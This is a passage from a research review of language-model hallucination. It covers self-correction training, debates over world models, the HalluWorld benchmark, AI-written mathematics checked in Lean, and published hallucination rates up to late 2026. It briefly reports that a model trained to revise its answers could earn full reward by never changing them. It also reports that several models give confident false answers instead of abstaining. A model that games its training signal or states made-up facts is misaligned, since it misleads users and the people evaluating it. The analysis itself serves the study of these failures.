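Another result fits this explanation less well. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B could normally solve, its final answer followed an inserted false claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from another source. Instructing the model to treat the memory as true raised the 3.3% to 70%.

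### Training models to correct themselves

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train models to correct their own answers. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of competition mathematics problems right on its first attempt and only 41.4% after revision. Training it on examples of successful corrections mostly taught it not to change its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and never changing it.

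Their method, SCoRe, works in two stages. The first rewards a right second attempt while keeping the model's first attempts close to what they were before training. This prevents the model from simply moving all the improvement into its first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of

α(*R*₂ − *R*₁)

to the second, where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With α set to 2, for example, repairing an error earns 3 on the second attempt, keeping a right answer earns 1, staying wrong earns 0 and spoiling a right answer costs 2.

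After training, accuracy was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The model corrected 14.5% of its errors, up from about 10%, and changed about 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones, down from 30%. So SCoRe improved revision mostly by teaching the model not to change correct answers. On the programming test HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 53.7% to 56.7% between attempts without the training, and from 52.4% to 64.6% after being trained on other programming problems.

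Both tests use answers that a program can mark during training, and SCoRe's results don't extend to factual claims. SCoRe's successors include S²R, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to verify and correct itself, and STaSC, which trains small models on corrections they generate. Wan and colleagues compared their own method with both, but only on puzzles and mathematics problems.

The approach can work for facts only if a model is better at judging factual answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found no such advantage when Qwen2 models answered trivia questions, and suggested that some tasks can't benefit from self-improvement. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes this. In its controlled experiments with invented facts, models were better at verifying facts than at producing them, but only for facts whose frequency in training fell within a certain range. *Mind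 the Gap* may have missed the advantage because its questions covered facts that the models had seen too often.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that training models to check their own answers can reduce factual errors. It trained models to question each factual answer and abstain if the answer failed the check. The models then gave substantially fewer false answers and only slightly fewer correct ones.

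This kind of training may teach a model false facts, because an example in which a model proposes a false fact and then rejects it still contains the false fact. This is less of a problem in arithmetic. *Do I Really Know?* addresses this risk by separating the lesson about how to verify from the false content in the examples. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) finds that models can remember false claims they generated during training. Penalising every false sentence, as Li and Ng's method does, might discourage this, but it could also discourage a model from proposing a doubtful answer and then correcting it.

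## Tests in fully known worlds and the case for an explicit world model

A consistency check needs a reliable record to compare answers against. Some critics argue that language models have no such record because they lack a world model, meaning a representation of what exists and how it changes. On this view, telling a model to review its answer achieves little.

An explicit world model is a separate representation of a situation's state and rules that a system can query and update, such as the board a chess program keeps in memory. An implicit one is information about the situation encoded in a network's internal activity, with no separate component that holds it.

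### The argument for an explicit model

Marcus's June 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of things in some part of the world. Such models are common in ordinary software. Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s, for example, had a model of the board that changed after every move. In a language model, by contrast, nobody can identify the place that stores everything about a particular person, or a procedure that updates it.

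Marcus thinks models hallucinate because they lack an explicit world model. ChatGPT described his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor, as British, although Wikipedia and thousands of other pages make his origins clear. A database would return the same birthplace every time, whereas ChatGPT reconstructs the answer from scattered pieces of text, so small changes in context can change it. The *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a list of summer books with real authors and made-up titles, which a catalogue linking authors to their books would have ruled out.

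The true facts in both examples were widely published, so a record built from the training text could have contained them. The same record would have a blank for a stranger's birthday, but the blank would still be useful, because a program can recognise an empty field and report that it has no answer, while a language model gives every date some probability. But when Marcus writes that models wouldn't need to hallucinate if they had reliable access to relevant databases, he combines two remedies: a better way to store facts and a source of facts that the model never learned.

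Marcus notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has also stressed the need for world models, but finds it unclear how LeCun defines the term. The definition matters because a network could fail Marcus's test while still keeping track of a situation.

The forum post *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* makes the weaker claim that language models contain many implicit world models, such as models of physics and of fantasy fiction, but switch between them without keeping them consistent. It compares this to improvised theatre. When a model is playing an expert and an expert would cite an article, the model makes one up to continue the scene.

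In the comments, the author suggests that choosing words by looking 50 tokens ahead would mostly eliminate hallucination. This might help when a false sentence leads to implausible text, but the next 50 tokens of a biography can read equally well whether the year given is 1953 or 1950. A commenter on *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* instead blames training, because it rewards "giving it a shot" over admitting ignorance. The commenter also points out that GPT-3.5 described a flying ball from *Harry Potter* as part of a fictional universe when asked about it, so it apparently distinguished fiction from reality.

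### Boards and robots inside networks

Marcus knew of one solid attempt to show that a generative network maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity. It concerned Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes on its hidden states could recover which squares were empty and which colour occupied the others. When the researchers altered the hidden states to encode a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on that board, so the network was also using this information.

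*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes similar evidence from Charles Jin, a PhD student at MIT. Jin trained a language model on short programs that control a simulated robot, along with the programs' inputs and outputs. Early in training, the model produced random instructions. Halfway through, its programs had the right syntax but did the wrong things. By about three-quarters of the way through, it wrote correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. A probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal activity.

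The probe might have worked out the robot's movements itself, since the programs determine them. To test this, Jin changed what the instructions meant and checked whether the probe could adapt. It could not, which suggests that the information about the original meanings came from the language model.

The philosopher Ben Levinstein told Communications of the ACM that language models hold "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", alongside shallower rules of thumb. This undermines the inference that language models have nothing to check against because they lack an explicit world model. Neither network has a separate board or robot that another program could query, but an implicit model can be used for checking if it is accurate and the network draws on it. The story-coherence study found cases where networks made little use of what they held.

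### Good directions from a false map

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes how an implicit world model can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to give turn-by-turn directions in New York City. The directions were almost always valid, but when the researchers reconstructed a model's implicit street map, they found hundreds of streets that don't exist. Some connected distant intersections, and others passed over the real grid.

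Valid answers can be a poor test of a world model. In Connect 4, where players drop counters into columns, a transformer can predict legal moves almost every time without learning the rules. Most columns have room for another counter during most of the game, so nearly any move is legal.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether a network treats situations as the same or different when it should:

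- **Sequence compression:** if two routes lead to the same intersection, the same next turns are possible, so the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Sequence distinction:** if two routes lead to different intersections, the network should recognise how the possible continuations differ.

None of the networks did well on these tests for New York, and only one had a coherent model of Othello, although nearly all their Othello moves were legal. Networks trained on random sequences formed more accurate models than those trained on strategic ones. Vafa told MIT that random players make bad moves that champions avoid, so random games include more of the moves the rules allow. The same kind of network can therefore learn a more or less accurate implicit model, depending on its training data.

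The false streets mattered once the researchers introduced detours. With 1% of streets closed, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Closing 1% of streets can affect far more than 1% of routes, because a longer route has more chances of meeting a closure. If each route used 40 stretches of street and the closures were random, about 33% of routes (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) would be affected. For routes of that length, the drop would mean that the network failed on nearly every route it had to change.

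A relation check within the network would not have corrected these directions. A route along a nonexistent street agrees with a map that contains the street, so the check would pass it. An explicit map with the same false streets would give equally bad directions, although people could inspect the map and delete those streets.

### HalluWorld's three settings

New York is a useful test because researchers have the true map. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, apply the same idea to hallucination in general by testing models in settings where the truth is fully specified. Their definition has three parts:

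- The **reference world** is *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*), where *S* is the current state, *H* is the history and *R* is the set of rules.
- The **view function** *V* determines how much of that world the model sees, and in what format.
- The **conflict policy** *P* determines which source to believe when two disagree, such as a sign and the model's own observations.

The reference world and the conflict policy together determine whether each claim is true. A hallucination is any observable claim that is false in the reference world. This definition covers more than confabulation because it includes miscounting, as when GPT-4o counted 15 blue balls in a grid that had 14.

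| Setting | What happens in it | What the model sees | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | An agent moves through rooms with doors, fire and rising water | A list of objects, a map drawn in characters, or both with earlier observations | 33 levels, 839 questions |
| Chess | A position from a real puzzle, changed by random legal moves, or a long game | The board, or only the list of moves | 7 kinds of question, about 50 positions each |
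| Terminal | GPT-4o-mini attempts software tasks on a Linux computer | A log of roughly 30,000 to 60,000 characters | 110 tasks, 529 questions |

The questions fall into five categories:

- **Perceptual** questions ask about something in view, such as the number of blue balls.
- **Memory** questions require the model to track changes, such as how many pieces one side has lost over 25 to 88 chess moves with no board shown.
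- **Causal** questions ask about consequences, such as which tiles will still be passable as a flood rises.
- **Uncertainty** questions test whether the model recognises when the evidence is insufficient, for example about the contents of a room it has never seen. Chess has none, because the board fully specifies the position.
- **Compound** questions combine evidence from several rooms, files or stages of a game.

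Strong models made few perceptual errors in the gridworlds. GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, got 0.4% of the perceptual questions wrong but 25.3% of the causal ones. The causal levels also include simple questions about what is present, so the 25.3% doesn't measure only how well the model predicts consequences.

Programs calculate the true answers in the gridworlds and chess. For the terminal tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the recorded log, and the researchers kept those it rated clear and difficult. These reference answers are less certain, and the method may favour models related to GPT-5.4.

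### When thinking helped and when it hurt

Some of the models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, which Liu and colleagues call thinking. In the gridworlds, thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's perceptual errors from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its causal errors from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's perceptual errors likewise fell from 2.8% to 1.1%, while its causal errors rose from 19.7% to 24.0%.

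Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer trace helps with perceptual questions because a careful reader can find the answers in the text. Causal questions require the model to simulate what happens next, and a longer simulation gives it more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate states. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the results from their other two settings don't fit it well. The table gives the causal error rate without thinking, then with medium thinking.

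| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1% → 25.2% | 50.0% → 48.0% | thinking only, 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% → 24.0% | 49.0% → 44.0% | 10.4% → 9.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.5% → 25.3% | 43.0% → 1.0% | 6.6% → 0.9% |

Chess also requires simulation, since the model must apply one or two moves and then examine the new position. Thinking almost eliminated GPT-5.5's errors there. Claude's small improvements could be due to chance, with only about 100 causal questions, but they don't suggest that thinking does harm. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5's causal error rate stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% whether reasoning was off or set to low, medium or high. Only the two Claude models made clearly more causal errors with thinking, and only in the gridworlds.

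The rules may explain the difference between chess and the gridworlds. The rules of chess are the same everywhere and appear many times in models' training data, while the gridworlds use invented rules. For example, two levels can have the same layout, but in one an action opens a gate permanently, and in the other the gate stays open only while whatever opened it remains in place. In some versions, the model must infer which rule applies. If it infers the wrong one, it can simulate every step correctly under that rule and still reach a false answer.

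Missing information about the rules can't be the whole explanation. When a notice stated the true rule for the permanent version, error rates fell in eight of the fifteen model settings tested but rose in five. For Opus 4.6 without thinking, the error rate rose from 28.4% to 42.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that written rules can disrupt a model's causal reasoning. That conclusion fits the results for Opus better than those for most of the other models.

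### Keeping track of a chess game

The chess results are the strongest evidence in HalluWorld that language models can track a changing world. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong number of captured pieces in 85.4% of games without thinking and in none with thinking. Thinking also reduced the share of positions in which it named an illegal move from 26% to zero, although it saw only a list of more than 40 moves.

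Marcus reports that the computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four and six moves. In HalluWorld, o3 named an illegal move in 6% of positions and o4-mini in none. The results aren't directly comparable, because a whole game offers many more chances for error than one question does, and Acher was trying to provoke mistakes. But GPT-5.5's record makes it hard to argue that language models can never keep track of a board.

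One possible reason thinking helps is that the model can write down the position after each move and refer back to it. In the tests without thinking, models had at most 256 tokens for an answer, which leaves little space to replay an 88-move game. If GPT-5.5 uses its trace this way, it is building something like an explicit world model in text. That would support the view that chess requires a record of the board, but not the view that a language model can't produce one. HalluWorld scores only the answers, so this explanation remains a guess. More space also isn't enough for every model, since GPT-5.4-mini still miscounted captures in 75% of games with thinking on.

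A second, conflicting description of a chess board raised error rates even in the best models. Liu and colleagues kept the correct board visible but added a FEN, a one-line code for a chess position, with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's overall error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. Comparing the two descriptions would reveal the conflict, but the model also needs to know which one to trust.

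Thinking had mixed effects on abstention. In the terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 got 19.2% of uncertainty questions wrong without thinking, 23.1% with medium thinking and 15.7% with high. Sonnet's error rate fell from 41.3% to 36.5% with medium thinking. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 got only 0.1% of such questions wrong, so recognising that evidence is missing seems much harder in a long, messy log.

In another gridworld experiment, models answered questions about the same states both during a conversation that recorded an agent's actions and observations and without that conversation. GPT-5.5's error rate was 27.4% with the conversation and 40.7% without it. Five of the twelve models did significantly better with the conversation, and none did significantly worse. Liu and colleagues credit the feedback between actions and observations, but the conversation may also have helped by preserving more of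 the history.

Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is fundamentally a failure of world modelling. Their definition nearly guarantees that conclusion, since it counts every false claim about the reference world as a hallucination. The conclusion does not imply that adding an explicit world model would remove the errors. HalluWorld also supplies most of the facts its questions require, so it provides little evidence about false claims on matters a model has never learned.

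### Mathematics without a checker

Relation checks should work best in mathematics, where the truth of a statement usually depends on what follows from the axioms. The exceptions are statements that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. A model that has learned the definitions and rules rarely lacks the information to find its errors.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin part of the region where they might lie.

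The model did much of this with little help. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. More than half the papers came with no computer-checkable proof, so a published formal check was not what kept those arguments valid over many pages.

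Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. This is snowballing between papers, since the dependent results assumed the faulty construction was correct. A relation check could also have caught the error, because the faulty line conflicted with the mathematics around it. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

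Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is not the model's wrong-answer rate, because OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and the release covers only 372 of them. On the rest, the model may have reported failure or written false proofs that somebody filtered out. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. That is too few to tell how often the model made mistakes along the way or how it found them.

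### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. If a line doesn't follow from the axioms, the definitions and what came before, the proof doesn't compile.

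This is an outside check, because a separate program performs it, but it adds no new facts about the world. It is a relation check that doesn't depend on the judgement of the model that wrote the proof. It would have caught the faulty sign, but none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI promised in its announcement to release more Lean code as it became available. For these results, the checker's visible role was to confirm a proof that the model had also written in ordinary mathematical prose.

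A checker can also guide the search for a proof. Google's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean and had to try again each time the checker rejected one, according to Communications of the ACM. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati favours combining language models with checkers because he thinks the models alone can't guarantee correctness. He also thinks this design is a poor fit for chatbots, and most of their claims have no equivalent of Lean to test them.

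Even in mathematics, a successful check establishes only what the code states. Xena gives an attempted version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*:

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although no proof of it would compile. A subtler mistake could produce a statement that is true and provable but different from the intended theorem.

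This happens in practice. Of 290 results with Lean code in the OpenAI release, Xena found that about 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for the manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that this code covered the main theorem, and in some cases it had probably released unfinished work.

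Someone has to compare the code with the intended theorem, which can be a large job. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand its statement run to about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, no one was known to have carefully checked the most complicated ones, and the successful proof was the best evidence that the statement was right. Presumably, a careless definition would often have made the statement false and so impossible to prove.

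By contrast, the statement of the zeta function result takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematics library, according to Leech and colleagues. A mathematician can easily compare those nine lines with the paper, then let Lean check the proof.

### No model, a wrong model or a missing fact

Lean is an explicit world model for mathematics, with definitions and rules that any program can query. It makes a model's proofs more trustworthy, but the model could write correct proofs without publishing a Lean version. GPT-5.5 likewise tracked chess games from lists of moves. The lack of a separate world model therefore can't be the general reason that language models make false claims, although adding one might prevent many of them.

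In New York, the problem was that the network's map was wrong. The causal levels of HalluWorld look partly similar, because a model can follow events carefully under a rule that doesn't apply. More reasoning from the same false street or rule may only produce a longer wrong answer, whereas better training data or a chance to observe what happens could correct the map or the rule.

Shearer's birthplace, by contrast, was almost certainly in the training text, and ChatGPT sometimes gave his nationality correctly. An explicit record would help, but so might a better way to retrieve what the network already holds. Communications of the ACM describes experiments by Mor Geva's group on questions such as who is the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Networks readily identified Stevie Wonder, but some failed to name his mother because they identified him too late in the sequence of layers. Written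 reasoning can help with such failures.

An explicit world model could reveal that a stranger's birthday is missing, but the date itself has to come from outside, for example through a search, and the search has to find the right entry. According to Communications of the ACM, systems that look up facts in a database often search by similarity of meaning, so they can return the record of someone with a similar name and career.

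## False claims by released models, 2025 to late 2026

Developers and independent evaluators publish error rates for released models. These rates can show whether newer models make fewer false claims, but they can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because each release also differs from the last in size, training data, later training and tools. A model can also change while keeping the same name. In 2025, OpenAI warned that its latest figures for o1 might differ slightly from those it had published at launch.

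### More claims, true and false

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 with a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests. There, OpenAI (2025) compared them with o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions on publicly known facts about people. On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated at twice the rate of o1, and o4-mini at three times the rate of o1.

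The table gives the accuracy and hallucination rates that OpenAI reported, as "right" and "wrong". The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Missed-question hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
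| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that both reported rates are shares of all questions, although OpenAI's description of the tests mentions accuracy on attempted answers. If they were shares of attempted answers, the rates of right and wrong answers should add up to 100%, but for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%. The SimpleQA figures for o4-mini are also close to the shares of all questions that Kalai and colleagues later published.

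On this reading, for every hundred PersonQA questions, o3 got 12 more right than o1, got 17 more wrong and left 29 fewer unanswered. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones, but said that more research was needed to find the cause. It explained o4-mini's results more simply, saying that smaller models know less about the world.

The comparison includes no model without reasoning, since o1 is a reasoning model too, but news coverage often treated these results as evidence that reasoning makes models hallucinate. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI had shared few details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result justified dozens of headlines (Willison, 2025). On SimpleQA, the rise from o1 to o3 was only 7 percentage points.

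The results still count against the expectation that a reasoning model will catch its own false claims. OpenAI wrote in the same card that its training teaches these models to recognise their mistakes, but o3 answered almost every question about people, including many it evidently lacked the information to answer.

The released versions of both new models could browse the web, but OpenAI did not state whether the models could do so in these tests. They probably couldn't, because SimpleQA asks for short facts that are documented online, and a model with a working search tool should answer far more than 49% of the questions correctly.

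### How much a prompt can change the rate

OpenAI's next small model, GPT-5-mini, made far fewer false claims on SimpleQA than o4-mini, almost entirely because it abstained more often.

The full-size GPT-5 is harder to compare with other models because its error rate depended heavily on how researchers asked the questions. Kalai and colleagues found that it got 44% of SimpleQA questions wrong. Zhao and colleagues, whose prompt told it to answer only when sure, found an error rate of only about 24% at high reasoning effort. The two tests also differed in other ways, but the 20-point gap is larger than many of the differences developers announce between models.

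### A test that counts abstentions separately

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is the longest-running public comparison that separates not knowing an answer from giving a false one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure whether a model recalls facts and whether it abstains when it doesn't know them. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences.

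Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers each question once, without tools. Search therefore can't explain differences between models.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

This is the missed-question hallucination rate, with partly right answers counted as misses. It measures false answers as a share of missed questions, not of all questions, so a model with 90% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate gives a false answer to only 5% of questions.

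The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At its launch in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first because of its low hallucination rate. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next, mainly because of their higher accuracy.

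By September 2026, leading models scored above 40 on the original version. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 42 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 43, but Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

This table combines results from both versions. The share of all questions answered wrongly, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from the published rates and net scores.

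| Model | Version | Right | Missed-question hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1 when these results came out, yet it gave wrong answers to roughly two-thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a model will admit ignorance. In mid-November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led on accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra came second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

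Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the high scores. Artificial Analysis found that net scores on published and unpublished questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. If models had memorised the published questions, they should have done noticeably better on them.

### Where a figure of 4.2% came from

In November 2026, Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* reported that Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1. But in Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon's rate is 11%, and the 4% rate is Argon's.

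The 4.2% figure also doesn't match Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions. Carbon missed 42% of the questions and answered 11% of those wrongly, which comes to about 4.6%, and rounding in the published figures can't explain the difference. The 4.2% is most likely Argon's, though Artificial Analysis may have revised its results for Carbon in early November. Google had made both models available only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, so neither figure describes what the public was using.

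Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. These rates come from different versions of the test, so comparing them is risky. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the public ones, added new ones and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. Removing easy questions can't have lowered Argon's rate much, because the rate leaves out every question a model gets right. The new and corrected questions may have lowered it, but then it is odd that Astra's rate hardly fell. Google may also have changed Argon between the two tests.

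### Scores that make guessing costly

Abstention may have become more common partly because some prominent tests now reward it. On AA-Omniscience, a wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it, so answering improves a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

Artificial Analysis also includes the results in its Intelligence Index, a combined score that developers can use to advertise their models. In version 5 of the index, AA-Omniscience accuracy contributes up to 10 points out of 100, and avoiding hallucination contributes up to 5. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20 has a hallucination rate of 50%, so it earns 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination. If it guessed instead of abstaining and got 5 of the 20 guesses right, its accuracy would rise to 65%, but its hallucination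 rate would rise to 100%, and its total would fall from 8.5 points to 6.5. Even if half of the guesses were right, it would earn only 7.

In the latest version of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, graders compare each piece of work with the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

These scoring rules are much closer to what Kalai and colleagues asked for than those of the benchmarks they surveyed. The rules may not be the reason for Argon's low rate, since Google may have had other reasons to train it to abstain. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't answer a question correctly, they still gave a wrong answer half the time instead of abstaining.

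### Errors that users reported

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's performance on cases that users flagged, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does the same for a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra. These cases are closer to real use than trivia questions about obscure people, and a fall in errors on them matters to users.

Tests on cases flagged by users can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If both are tested only on the questions the first model got wrong, the first has an error rate of 100% by definition and the second has an error rate of 10%. The test would show a 90-point improvement, although the models are equally accurate overall. In practice, the distortion would be smaller because some questions are hard for every model,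 so errors overlap. It would also depend on which models the users were talking to when they flagged the cases.

In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, OpenAI presented the model as a significant improvement in factuality. Blake's *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (2026) reports that factual errors on OpenAI's own benchmarks fell from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort. The 53.6% figure is presumably for GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI used as its main comparison at launch.

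A long reasoning trace can't explain a fall of that size at low effort. Terra must have improved in some other way, such as knowing more, abstaining more often or making better use of a short trace. Distinguishing between these would require the number of right answers and abstentions as well as the error rate. Results at higher effort would show whether more reasoning helps Terra or harms it.

### What search adds and what it leaves

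*HalluHard* (2026) tests the same model with and without web search on 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Each conversation has several turns, so a model can build on its earlier errors, much as in the snowballing experiments.

Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and in more than 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with thinking and search also hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Search therefore removed up to half of Claude's false claims, more than most changes in reasoning effort did in controlled experiments. These rates are much higher than the wrong-answer rates on AA-Omniscience, but the tests count different things. A long answer about case law contains many claims that could be false, while a trivia question has one answer.

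The errors that remain with search show why an outside check can fail. A model may find a real paper with the right title and authors, then attribute to it a finding that the paper doesn't contain. *HalluHard* notes that such errors are easy to miss without reading the full paper. Someone who only confirmed that the reference existed would accept the claim. To catch the error, the model also has to read the relevant passage and compare its claim with that passage, which is a relation check on text from the search.

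In a study of chatbot platforms by the marketing firm First Page Sage, citations on the three lowest-ranked platforms were wrong more often than the answers they supported, Voss reports. Platforms had a hallucination rate of 8.6% when they combined web search with extended reasoning, according to Blake. Because both were on, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of either. In the same study, an instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%, although it supplied no new facts.

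### Knowledge, abstention and reasoning

Where an evaluator publishes both accuracy and the missed-question hallucination rate, it is possible to separate two sources of change:

wrong-answer rate = (1 − accuracy) × missed-question hallucination rate.

From Argon to Carbon, accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 rose from 48% to 58%, but wrong answers also rose, from 2.1% of all questions to 4.6%. Carbon abstained on a smaller share of the questions it missed, which raised the hallucination rate from 4% to 11%. If the rate had stayed at 4%, Carbon's wrong answers would have fallen to 1.7% of all questions.

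By the same calculation, the hallucination rate accounts for most of the difference in wrong answers between Argon and GPT-6 Astra in September. If Astra had kept its 63% accuracy but had Argon's 15% hallucination rate, it would have answered about 6% of questions wrongly instead of 19%.

This separation is imperfect, because a model that abstains when uncertain also misses some questions it would have answered correctly. Argon's accuracy on the original test was 5 points lower than that of an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon might have scored as high if it had not abstained when uncertain. Testing this would require making it guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

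There is much less public evidence on whether longer reasoning helps. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly at its highest effort setting and 67% at the next highest. With 3,000 questions and one attempt at each, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Both settings allow a great deal of reasoning, so the result doesn't show how a little reasoning compares with a lot.

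Hallucination rates also show no consistent relationship with how much a model writes. On the Intelligence Index, Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra 27,000, and Argon had the lower hallucination rate. But on the later version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 173,000 tokens per task and Carbon 123,000, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a much higher rate. These counts include coding and office work as well as factual questions, so they only roughly indicate how long each model reasoned about a fact.

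Even a clear gain from abstention doesn't show how the model came to abstain. Argon may have learned in training to decline unfamiliar questions without examining them. Or it may draft an answer in its reasoning trace, detect a conflict with other information it has learned, and then abstain. Both would produce the same 4%. Testing Argon on the same questions with its reasoning cut short would help distinguish these explanations, because its false claims should increase sharply only in the second case.
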